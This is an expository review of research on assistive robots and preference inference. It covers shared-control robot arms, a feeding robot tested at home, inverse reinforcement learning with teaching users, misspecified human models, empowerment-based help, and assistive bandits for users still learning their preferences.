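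Unexpected motion also explains some of the dislike. One of Javdani's participants complained of movements that they hadn't planned and had to compensate for. Recordings of another participant, who preferred blending, suggest that better inference wouldn't be enough to fix this. The researchers calculated how the assistant would have moved if it had known the true target, and the participant's commands sometimes opposed that motion too, because the assistant planned a different route from the one the participant wanted. The participant still finished sooner with the assistant than with blending.

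The route came from the cost function, the formula the assistant tries to minimise. It penalised distance from a good grasp but ignored collisions. It also penalised the squared difference between the arm's motion and the user's command, so Javdani and colleagues had tried to allow for the user's control. But to calculate later costs, the assistant assumed that the user would let go of the joystick and let the assistant finish the task. This made the calculation simpler and less sensitive to errors in the human model, but it gave no value to the user's steering from then on.

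More practice might have changed some participants' opinions. One disliked hindsight optimization at first but came to prefer it slightly, and three recorded grasps with each method are too few to show what participants would eventually prefer. Those who liked it had also changed how they steered. One let the arm do most of the moving and nudged it only to correct its choice of object.

The model leaves out such changes because it assumes that people steer as if they had no help. Aronson and Short (2024) found that participants noticed when the assistance changed and planned how to adapt their steering to it. In a second study, in a public space, people managed to pick up a cup even though the assistance pushed the arm towards the wrong goals. A high success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the help is good, because users may be correcting for it.

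### Letting users set the amount of help

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the right blend of user and robot control depends partly on the user. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, argued that nobody could write down everything a user cares about, so they left the cost function undefined and had users adjust the assistance until it suited them.

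Seventeen people took part, four of them men with spinal cord injuries. They used a joystick to move a robotic arm into position to grasp or scoop from one of two objects. The assistance had three settings: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the size of that maximum. After trying several preset levels, users said things like "more" or "little less" to an operator, who adjusted the settings. This took ten minutes on average.

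Each person did this for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds of adjustment. In seven rounds, the chosen level was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 it required more switching between joystick modes. Gopinath and colleagues infer that people were minimising something more complicated than time or effort. The seven slow rounds are weak evidence for this, because with only three trials at each level, chance would produce a gap that large in at least a sixth of comparisons, or five or six of the 34 rounds, even if the two levels were equally fast.

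The way users readjusted the help for their second task is a better reason to believe them. Uninjured participants reduced it and performed worse, while injured participants increased it and performed better. Users who can steer easily seem to give up some speed for control, while injured users find steering harder and so hand over more of it. A designer who tested a robotic arm only on students could easily conclude that everyone wants less help.

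With the assistance levels people chose, the difference in speed between injured and uninjured users was no longer statistically significant. Gopinath and colleagues describe the two groups as statistically equivalent, which is too strong for a comparison with only four injured people.

In surveys, disabled adults who operate assistive robots have also said they prefer shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control, according to *SARI* (2022). The paper notes that current methods need prior information about the user's tasks. An assistant can be given that information when the only goals are two objects on a table, but a home contains many goals that are not on the assistant's list.

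### Eating with a robot outside the laboratory

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington feeding robot that doesn't have to infer the user's goals. The robot is an arm, mounted on a wheelchair or a hospital table, that users control through a web page. The user taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate, and an image model offers three possible outlines of it. Once the user picks one, the arm skewers the food, waits for permission and brings it to the user's mouth. The user can pause the arm at any point and steer it directly.

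Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with the help of a robot arm in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The arm picked up food on 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) puts the figure at about 80%. Earlier research by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, found that users considered that success rate good enough. Users resolved 47 problems through the web page, 22 of them during one man's meal because his phone kept showing full-screen pop-ups. The researchers had to step in 24 times, for example to move the plate or restart software.

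The robot was also slow. A typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Users still rated it above their caregivers for control and independence. Their usability grades ranged from A+ to F, and the F came from a man whose existing way of feeding himself did much of what the robot did.

Jonathan Ko, a co-author of the paper who has quadriplegia, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Without his steering, the arm brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth in six of the meals and picked up at least 80% in five. Poor light interfered with the face detector, as did reflections from Ko's forehead until a caregiver put a cap on him. Damage to the camera mount during transport put the fork off centre. The planning software sometimes rejected every route to the food because a joint would have turned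 too far.

Ko worked around many of these failures. When he didn't trust the face detector near his eyes, he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many commands, so he changed the arm's resting position until he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint, which took only one button. He still ate all ten meals with the robot. He called it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself without frustration, even though meals took three times as long as usual.

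Ko wanted control over only some things. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the arm's map of nearby obstacles, he told them to automate it. Control in the joystick experiments mostly meant steering, but for Ko it also meant deciding what to eat and when, and being able to take over when the arm failed. An assistant can do nearly all of the moving and still leave those decisions to the user, which may be part of why people who find steering hard accept more help.

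These trials fall just short of deployment, because researchers set up the robot, cut the food and watched the software at every meal, and Ko had helped design what he was testing. The failures are still informative, because they had little to do with guessing which food he wanted.

Other work on feeding robots has found similar obstacles. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) names cost, complexity and limited adaptability as persistent barriers. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) tested a new utensil with disabled care home residents, using a feeding robot already on sale. In Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026), users' concerns about spoon-feeding included the amount of food on the spoon and whether it would arrive safely.

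Inference is more useful for timing, since a user who is chewing or talking can't easily give a spoken command. *WAFFLE* (2025) used wearable sensors to predict when a person was ready for the next bite. In an earlier round of testing, participants opened their mouths in response to the approaching fork, and the system misread this and stopped the arm. Javdani's model leaves out this kind of response to the robot. After changing the system, the researchers tested it in the homes of two people with motor impairments, who could choose among five levels of how readily the arm acted on a prediction. One chose the lowest level and the other chose the highest.

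### What the cost function leaves out

Inferring a goal from a few visible objects transferred fairly well from the toy models to people steering real robot arms. Javdani's participants saved time and effort, and Gopinath's, including those with spinal cord injuries, rated the assistant 5.1 out of 7 on average for perceiving their goals accurately. The feeding trials didn't test this, because users tapped on a picture of the food and the robot didn't have to infer their goal.

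The cost function transferred badly. A model that counts only time and steering predicts that users will choose the fastest help, but uninjured users turned it down and Ko was happy to eat slowly. Adding a fixed penalty for loss of control would not fix the model, because how much help people wanted depended on their injuries, the difficulty of the task and whether they trusted the assistant.

Researchers have begun to treat these preferences as another thing for the assistant to learn. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways for people with paralysis to describe in their own words how fast a kitchen robot should move, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. A hidden human operator controlled how the robot handled objects, so participants were judging a more capable robot than they could have at home.

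Learning such preferences once may not be enough. Ko enjoyed the robot at dinner, when he was eating for pleasure, but at breakfast he felt he should be working, and the same slow bites were a nuisance. He couldn't work while he ate, because he had to watch the arm and couldn't dictate with his mouth full. He also considered his caregivers' time, and said it would be reasonable for them to feed him instead if setting up the robot took too long. The shared payoff in an assistance game doesn't separately account for a caregiver, who bears some of the burden of the help but is neither the user nor the assistant.

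## Can an assistant read what people want from what they do?

Javdani's robot arm only had to work out which of three objects the user wanted. A preference such as how close a full cup may pass to a laptop is harder to infer, and an assistant may have to learn it by watching the user carry cups. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the assistant looks for the reward function that best explains what the user did. Most versions assume that the user is only trying to do the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a user who knows the assistant is learning will often do better by also trying to teach it, which breaks this assumption.

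### Do people teach?

In the paperclip and staple example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the user should make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), even if one is worth slightly more than the other.

They also simulated a board on which some areas are worth more than others. The user steers a robot from the centre for half the time, then the assistant takes over from a random position. Both know where the areas are, but only the user knows what each is worth. A user who only wants reward goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the assistant learns which area is best but little about the others. A teaching user gives up some reward to visit both good areas, which better prepares the assistant to start from anywhere. Across 500 random sets of values, the assistant lost less reward after watching the teaching user.

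This assistant did not interpret the user's behaviour as teaching. It learned most when it expected a moderately noisy user, because an assistant that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many sets of values that lead to the same best path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger assistance games in which the assistant did interpret the user's behaviour as teaching, and that assistant earned the user more reward.

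All of these users were programs that computed what they ought to do. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested people in *Showing versus Doing*. In their first experiment, sixty people recruited online moved across a grid to one of three marked squares. Some earned a bonus for reaching the target square, while others earned it if a partner, who saw their path but didn't know the target, did well afterwards. For two of the squares, one route revealed the target earlier than another. People with a partner took that route in an average of 1.8 out of three rounds, compared with 1.1 for those without one.

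In the second experiment, another sixty people crossed a board with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either harmless or took away two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules, and the participants knew which set applied. People who were only playing took efficient routes, while those who were teaching stepped on several harmless colours and sometimes walked back and forth over them. The teachers revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which did not account for teaching, recovered the rules better from the teachers' paths than from the players'.

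So people can teach through their actions without being told how. But the participants believed they were teaching another person, and people may treat a machine differently. Teaching also required almost no sacrifice, since crossing harmless tiles carried no penalty and the two groups won about the same number of points. The experiment therefore hardly tested the theory's stronger prediction that users will accept a worse result now so that the assistant does better later.

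In *Show or Tell?*, a 2020 study, participants taught by playing a game, but most simply played for the highest possible score. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone, and the rounds in which they scored lower showed no clear teaching strategy. An assistant's model of its users should therefore allow for some who teach and others who don't, even when all of them have a reason to.

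### Should the assistant expect teaching?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for an assistant to assume that its user is literal or pedagogic. A literal assistant assumes that the user acts without trying to teach it. A pedagogic assistant assumes that the user is trying to teach a literal assistant. Either assistant can be paired with either kind of user, and in two of the four pairings the assistant is wrong about the user.

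In one example, an assistant is trying to learn whether people may walk on the grass in a park. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal user is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic user always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the user takes the pavement, a literal assistant that started with a 50% belief that the grass is forbidden raises that belief to 67%. A pedagogic assistant becomes certain that it is forbidden, because a pedagogic user would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

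To see what these beliefs are worth, suppose the assistant then has to run an errand across the park. Cutting over the grass gains 4 points if that is allowed and loses 4 if it isn't. Keeping to the edge of the grass gains 2 or loses 0.5, and the pavement scores zero. After seeing the user on the pavement, the literal assistant hedges and takes the edge, while the pedagogic assistant stays on the pavement. Both cut across if they saw the user on the grass. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average scores are:

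| User | Assistant | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 2.00 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.75 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.25 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the two parties share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff of user H with assistant R, and use 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof has three steps:

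1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic assistant is by definition the best response to a pedagogic user.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic user is by definition someone who does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal user does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal user.

An assistant that takes a teaching user literally therefore never does worse than one that treats a literal user as a teacher. This holds even if the user teaches imperfectly, as long as they teach well enough to satisfy the second step.

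The literal assistant is the cautious choice because, by the theorem, its worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic assistant's worst. But the theorem doesn't show that it does better on average. In the park, the two assistants score the same if half of all users teach, and the pedagogic one scores more if most do. The cautious choice can also fail, as in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, where only an assistant that expected teaching could avoid the wrong shape.

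### The test with people

Milli and Dragan then used the paths from Ho's second experiment. Each assistant watched a path and guessed which of the eight sets of rules the person had in mind. As the theorem predicts, guesses were significantly worse when an assistant interpreted literal people as teachers than when it interpreted teachers literally. Surprisingly, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. The pedagogic assistant had done better with simulated teachers, so a designer who relied on that test would have made the wrong choice.

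The pedagogic assistant's human model came from later work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen its settings to match these people's behaviour. Milli and Dragan suspected that the people differed too much from one another. The literal model was the better fit for 90% of the people who were only playing, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

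That explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic assistant would still have been ahead. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. Ho's first experiment contains a possible example. People walking to the corner square swerved more often when they were teaching, which the model had not predicted. They may have been trying to show that they were heading directly for the square.

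A more accurate model of how people choose may not help an assistant infer what they want. Milli and Dragan built a model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices. It predicted people's steps far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but the assistant's guesses about the rules did not improve.

A model can get better at predicting people's actions while getting worse at inferring their goals. In what amounts to a small example by Milli and Dragan, two of three users with goal A went left and one went straight on. Of six users with goal B, two went straight on and four went right. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another predicts B users' actions less accurately because it puts their probability of going straight on at two thirds instead of one third. Under both models, only going straight on leaves the goal ambiguous. In that case, the accurate model gives A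 and B equal probability. The inaccurate one gives B a probability of two thirds, which is closer to the truth, since two of the three users who went straight on had goal B. Over these three ambiguous cases, the inaccurate model gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate one.

The assistant does better with the inaccurate human model here because two errors cancel out. It initially assumes that A and B are equally common, but B was twice as common in the data. If it started from the right frequencies, it would do better with the accurate model. Real assistants seldom know how common each goal is, though, so a designer who improves the human model and checks only its predictions may make the assistant worse.

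### How wrong can the human model be?

An assistant that fails to expect teaching makes a fairly mild mistake. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated users with systematic biases and found that a biased user was sometimes easier to learn from, if the assistant knew about the bias. Wrongly treating the user as Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a user who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because a much larger one is more than four steps away. An assistant that assumes the user saw both will conclude that the small reward is worth almost as much as the large one.

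The assistant can also be wrong about which options the user had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't evaluate the cheaper of two products and buys the one in flashy packaging. An assistant that thinks the shopper compared them properly will wrongly conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the assistant believes the user picked the worst available option and learns the opposite of what the user wants. Some such mistakes do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid making one may be able to choose a safer one.

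Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relationship between error in the human model and error in the inferred reward. Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joystick, a user can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the assistant can still infer a reward whose error, measured as a squared distance, is more than half the largest possible.

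The proof constructs a user with an unusual bias. Suppose the user picks a number between 0 and 1, and the assistant takes a high number as a sign that θ is high. The user's θ is close to 0, but the user hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1 and happens to pick from it. The interval is so narrow that the user's overall behaviour barely differs from the model. But the assistant has seen only that one choice, so it concludes that θ is close to 1.

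Hong and colleagues consider such a user unlikely, since the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the assistant observes. They then proved a more encouraging result for better-behaved users:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

Here θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ is the assistant's estimate. D is the average KL divergence between the user's real choice probabilities and the model's, in the situations the user meets. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The constant c describes how sharply the user's behaviour points to one value of θ. If c is 1 and D is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.32. That is about a third of the range for a preference that runs from 0 to 1, so the limit is useful only if the human model is very accurate or the behaviour very revealing.

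The result requires that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found a nine-cell gridworld that violates this requirement, where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that an assistant relying on the bound where its conditions fail could be badly wrong without any sign of it.

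In their experiments, smaller errors in the assistant's model of the human went with smaller errors in the reward it inferred. In one experiment, based on the video game Lunar Lander, the assistant had to infer the position of the landing pad. Ten people played the game, often crashing because they didn't allow for gravity, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The assistant's estimates of the pad's position improved as the researchers moved its model of the human from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The imitation also stood in for the user, so the test used a simulated user trained on real people, and the assistant had only one number to learn.

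Hong and colleagues conclude that work on better human models will be worthwhile. Milli and Dragan's example is a reason for some caution, because the upper bound on the error can fall while the error itself rises.

### Behaviour that fits every goal

All of these results assume a model of the human that is at least roughly right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that observation alone can never supply such a model. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The assistant sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

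Too many combinations fit. Suppose a cook always reaches for the spices. The same behaviour could come from:

- a cook who likes spicy food and plans well;
- a cook who hates spicy food and reliably does the opposite of what they want;
- a cook who wants nothing and reaches for the spices whatever the reward.

Watching the cook for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant already knows what the cook would do in every situation. Acting cautiously doesn't help much either, because whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

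Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and found that it favours the wrong answers. A program in which the person wants nothing and just behaves as observed needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of the person's desires and biases is longer. Reversing the realistic account, so that the person wants the opposite and plans backwards, adds almost nothing to its length. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest, but that would build the assumption about which answer is right into the language.

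They propose giving the assistant what they call normative assumptions, claims about people's goals or reasoning that no observation could establish. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some such assumptions. One simple example is Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the cook who plans backwards.

The bound from Hong and colleagues is a partial reply, since it implies that the assumption need not be exactly right. It doesn't refute the argument, because the proof takes for granted that only one reward fits the user's behaviour best. Experiments avoid the problem when researchers tell participants the rules, as they did with Ho's participants, so Milli and Dragan could check every guess. An assistant in someone's home has no such record, so the choice of assumption matters more there than in the laboratory.

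### When the goal is not on the list

Even with a good model of human behavior, an assistant can't infer what a user wants if that goal isn't among the ones it considers. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the assistant assigns probabilities only to those goals, and the probabilities add up to one even if none of the goals is right.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot arm a way to detect when its list of possible goals may not include the user's. Designers normally fix K, the Boltzmann model's setting for the user's reliability, in advance, but this robot estimates K along with the goal. The estimate is high if some goal on the list makes the user's behaviour look sensible. If the user looks clumsy under every goal on the list, the estimate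 is low, and the robot should doubt that the list is complete.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee across a table. The assistant's model included three things they might care about: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, the assistant inferred this goal correctly and confidently from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which its model did not include, the assistant had low confidence in all its inferences.

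The method failed when a goal missing from the assistant's list resembled one on it. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the assistant confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop. The assistant also had trouble with a goal that was on the list. The designers had defined closeness to the table as a sum over the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup straight to the table and slide it along. People lowered the cup gradually instead, so any single demonstration looked clumsy to the assistant, and it identified their goal only after combining all twelve.

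Another group of twelve people corrected the robot by pushing it as it moved. To judge a push, the assistant calculates the smallest push u* that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about, and compares it with the actual push u:

K = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the user can push, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. If a push of 3 units would have been enough, a push of 3.2 gives an estimate about 13 times as high as a push of 5. Someone trying to straighten a tilted cup may also move it closer to the table as a side effect. The push is an inefficient way to lower the cup, so the assistant learns little about the table from it. An ordinary learning method treats the push as a request to change the height.

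When people corrected something that was missing from the list, the new method came significantly closer to the intended movement than the ordinary method did. When the list was complete, there was no significant difference. Participants' ratings of how much unwanted learning they had to handle also differed significantly between the methods, but their ratings of whether the robot understood them or did the task as they wanted did not. That makes sense, because an assistant that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing from it but still doesn't learn what the person wanted. The researchers also showed participants the movement they were supposed to teach, so the corrections weren't based on the participants' own preferences.

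Bobu and colleagues expect detection to become harder as the list grows. A long list nearly always contains some goal that roughly explains what the user has just done, so the assistant will attribute the mismatch to the user's clumsiness. It may take many varied examples to rule out every goal on the list.

### Adding words to actions

A user can often resolve this kind of ambiguity with words. In *Show or Tell?*, some participants taught through a chat window, where they could write that "pink is high positive" instead of collecting objects to reveal their value. But words depend on what both people can see. Colour terms made up 13% of the words teachers used with full visibility but less than 2% with partial visibility, when teachers instead described where particular objects were. According to the study's subtitle, demonstration is more robust than explanation to changes in what the two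 people can see.

People also leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines incomplete instructions with the user's actions. It assumes that the user has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. It works as follows:

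1. For each possible goal, the assistant works out a joint plan.
2. It calculates how likely a Boltzmann-rational user with that plan would be to act as the user has.
3. It uses a language model to estimate how likely such a user would be to phrase part of the plan in the words the user chose.
4. It combines these probabilities into a belief about the goal and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

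If the user puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, for example, CLIPS brings three of each. Like Javdani's robot, it doesn't treat its own past actions as evidence about the user. If it did, it might conclude from having stood still that the user's goal needed no help.

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles, in which the user wants one of four gems that are often behind locked doors, and on 25 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household. They also asked 100 people to judge what the user in the puzzles wanted. The table shows the average probability that CLIPS and the human judges gave to the true goal. Even a perfect reasoner would score below 1, because some problems don't contain enough information to identify the goal.

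| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Actions and words (human judges) | 0.67 | not tested |

In the puzzles, inferring which of four gems the user wanted from actions alone worked little better than guessing, but the actions helped a lot once the user had spoken. CLIPS also saved the simulated user effort. The user had to put in 46% more effort in the puzzles when CLIPS didn't have the user's words, and more than 50% more with an assistant that took the instructions literally.

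OpenAI's GPT-4V, which could interpret both images and text, gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29. But it was a 2023 model working from a single picture, and models have improved so much since then that this result is no reason to think a current model would need CLIPS's explicit planning. The finding about evidence is more likely to remain true as models improve. METR's developers also put their requests into words, and their coding agents still missed unwritten knowledge about the projects.

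The researchers wrote the puzzles and simulated the user with a program that followed the same kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The human judges' answers correlated closely with those of CLIPS, which provides some independent support, but the judges watched the user and did not need help themselves. CLIPS also checks every possible goal in turn, which is feasible with four gems but not with everything a person might want from a computer.

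### Helping without inferring the goal

Another response is to give up on finding the goal and help the user do whatever they choose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how strongly the user's present action affects what happens later. For an action a and a later state s⁺, it is the average of

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

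where s is the present state. Suppose a user in a corridor is equally likely to try the door on the left or the one on the right. If both are open, the user's choice decides which room they end up in, and empowerment is log₂ 2, or one bit. If the right-hand door is locked and the user ends up in the left room either way, it is zero. The assistant can therefore gain a bit by unlocking the door, without knowing which room the user wants.

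The paper also proves that high empowerment over a long enough period guarantees a certain level of actual reward for the user, if the user is Boltzmann-rational and could reach every state, and if all goals are equally likely in a certain technical sense. The guarantee applies to the average over all those goals, not to a particular user, who might want the one thing that the assistant's help makes harder.

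The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, using a program trained to imitate people as the user. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new method, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the user's reward, so bad inference was worse than none. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. In one of them, the assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. This meant the user's choice had more effect, but filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner.

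No real people took part. The robot arm studies suggest that some people would like such an assistant, because users valued control, which the usual cost function left out. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to empowerment. Instead of assuming something about how people pursue their goals, the method assumes that more influence over the future is good for them, and watching people can't establish either assumption.

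The paper's own counterexample is a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, so an assistant that protected their options might hinder their decision. More control can also be unwelcome when it takes work. Jonathan Ko, for example, preferred not to edit his feeding robot's map of obstacles. Editing it would have given him more influence over the arm, as choosing each bite did, so an assistant that measures only influence cannot tell which of the two he cared about.

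## Can an assistant help people who are still learning what they like?

A cook with four unfamiliar spice mixes can't show an assistant which one they like best, because they don't know yet. Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that users know what they want and sometimes fail to act on it. Someone who is still finding out makes a different kind of mistake, since a bad first impression can affect all the choices that follow and not only the current one.

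Chan and colleagues designed the assistive bandit for users who are still learning what they like. Each round, the user asks for an arm, and the assistant, which never sees the rewards, decides which arm to pull. The user then sees which arm the assistant pulled and the reward it gave, and takes this into account in the next request. The assistant can learn only from the user's requests and its own pulls, but it can still help by trying arms the user would have skipped and by smoothing out erratic choices.

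### Helping someone who already knows

If the user knows the best arm and only slips occasionally, the assistant's job is easy. Suppose the user asks for each arm i with a fixed probability f(i), and asks for the best arm more often than any other. The assistant counts the requests and pulls the most popular arm. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret, however long the game lasts, is at most

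Σ (μ* − μ(i)) / (√f* − √f(i))²

where the sum runs over the worse arms, and μ* and f* are the best arm's average payout and its probability of being requested. Take two arms that pay 0.7 and 0.5 on average. If the user asks for the better one nine times in ten, the limit is 0.5. If the user asks for it only six times in ten, the limit is about 9.9, but the losses still stop growing eventually. Someone who has to discover the payouts by playing can't do so well in general, because the regret of even the best bandit algorithms grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

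### How one bad dinner can settle the matter

The same counting rule can fail badly with a learner. Suppose the cook has a familiar spice mix worth 0.5 a night and a new one that is worth 1 on 70% of nights and 0 on the rest, averaging 0.7. The cook tries the new mix first, out of curiosity, and then asks for whichever mix has the higher average so far, or the familiar one if they tie. The assistant serves the mix the cook has requested more often, or the one just requested if the counts are equal.

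There is a 30% chance that the first dinner fails. The new mix then has an average of 0, so on the second night the cook asks for the familiar one. Each mix has now been requested once, and the tie rule gives the cook the familiar mix. On the third night the familiar mix leads by two requests to one, and its lead grows every night after that. The new mix keeps its average of 0 because nobody tries it again. The cook loses 0.2 a night from the second night on, or 19.8 over the first hundred nights.

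A different tie rule wouldn't help this cook. If the assistant served the new mix again on the second night and it succeeded, the mix's average would rise only to 0.5. The cook would still ask for the familiar mix on the third night, and the familiar mix would take the lead.

A cook this cautious would have got stuck without an assistant too, so the assistant only fails to help. But it harms a more adventurous cook, who picks one of the two mixes at random one night in ten. Without the assistant, this cook would try the new mix again about once every twenty nights and eventually find out that it is better, but the assistant treats those requests as mistakes and overrules them. After a failed first dinner, there is about an 86% chance that the assistant never serves the new mix again.

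Chan and colleagues use a bandit of this kind, with one known arm and one unknown, to prove that the counting rule can leave a greedy learner with a permanent loss. The rule counts every request as new evidence of what the cook likes, even though all the requests for the familiar mix result from one bad dinner.

The remedy is to make the user try things again. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can bring the average regret per round down to zero if the user asks most often for the arm with the best average so far. The assistant pulls each arm at increasingly long intervals, and otherwise pulls the one the user has requested most. It might serve the new mix on nights 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. That takes only 99 of the first 10,000 nights, but is enough for the cook to learn that the mix is worth about 0.7 and start asking for it. The assistant may be slow to follow, because if the cook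 starts asking for the mix on night 1,000, the new requests won't outnumber the old ones until about night 2,000.

### Bad learners who are easy to help

Some people who learn badly are easier to help than people who learn well. One example is a user who follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift when choosing among arms that return either 1 or 0. The user asks for the same arm again if it has just returned 1, and otherwise asks for a different one at random. With two arms that return 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, this user asks for the better arm only five-eighths of the time, however long the game goes on.

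The rule also reveals every payout. After the assistant pulls an arm, the user asks for it again if it paid out and for another if it didn't. The assistant can reconstruct the whole record this way and run the best available bandit algorithm on it, treating the user's requests as reports of payouts, not as orders. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then match the lowest regret possible for a player who sees the payouts directly.

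This requires the user to keep following the rule while the assistant ignores most of their requests. People steering robot arms disliked losing control even when it made them faster, so users might not put up with this for long. If the assistant has to carry out every request it sees, the advantage of win-stay, lose-shift shrinks, because each report uses up one of the user's pulls.

A more general result is that an assistant can pick the best of N arms with a chance of error of at most f only if the user's requests carry at least (1 − f)·log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. For 64 arms and a 10% chance of error, that is 4.4 bits. Users who always ask for the same thing out of habit don't provide this information, and better reasoning by the assistant can't make up for it.

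### Which learner does the assistant expect?

Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to assist several kinds of simulated user, each with four arms and 50 pulls. The assisted win-stay, lose-shift user had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across all the simulated users, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best arm ended with less regret (correlation −0.82).

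The table shows how much the assistant changed the user's total reward when it had the right model of the user and when it had one of two wrong ones.

| Simulated user | Right model | Assumes a mostly greedy learner | Assumes the user already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy, with some random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks an arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
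| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners would have been better off with no assistant than with one that assumed they already knew their preferences. An assistant that assumed a mostly greedy learner was much safer, since it helped every user except the one who was already close to optimal. Even an assistant with the right model of that user slightly harmed them, because training only approximates the best assistance.

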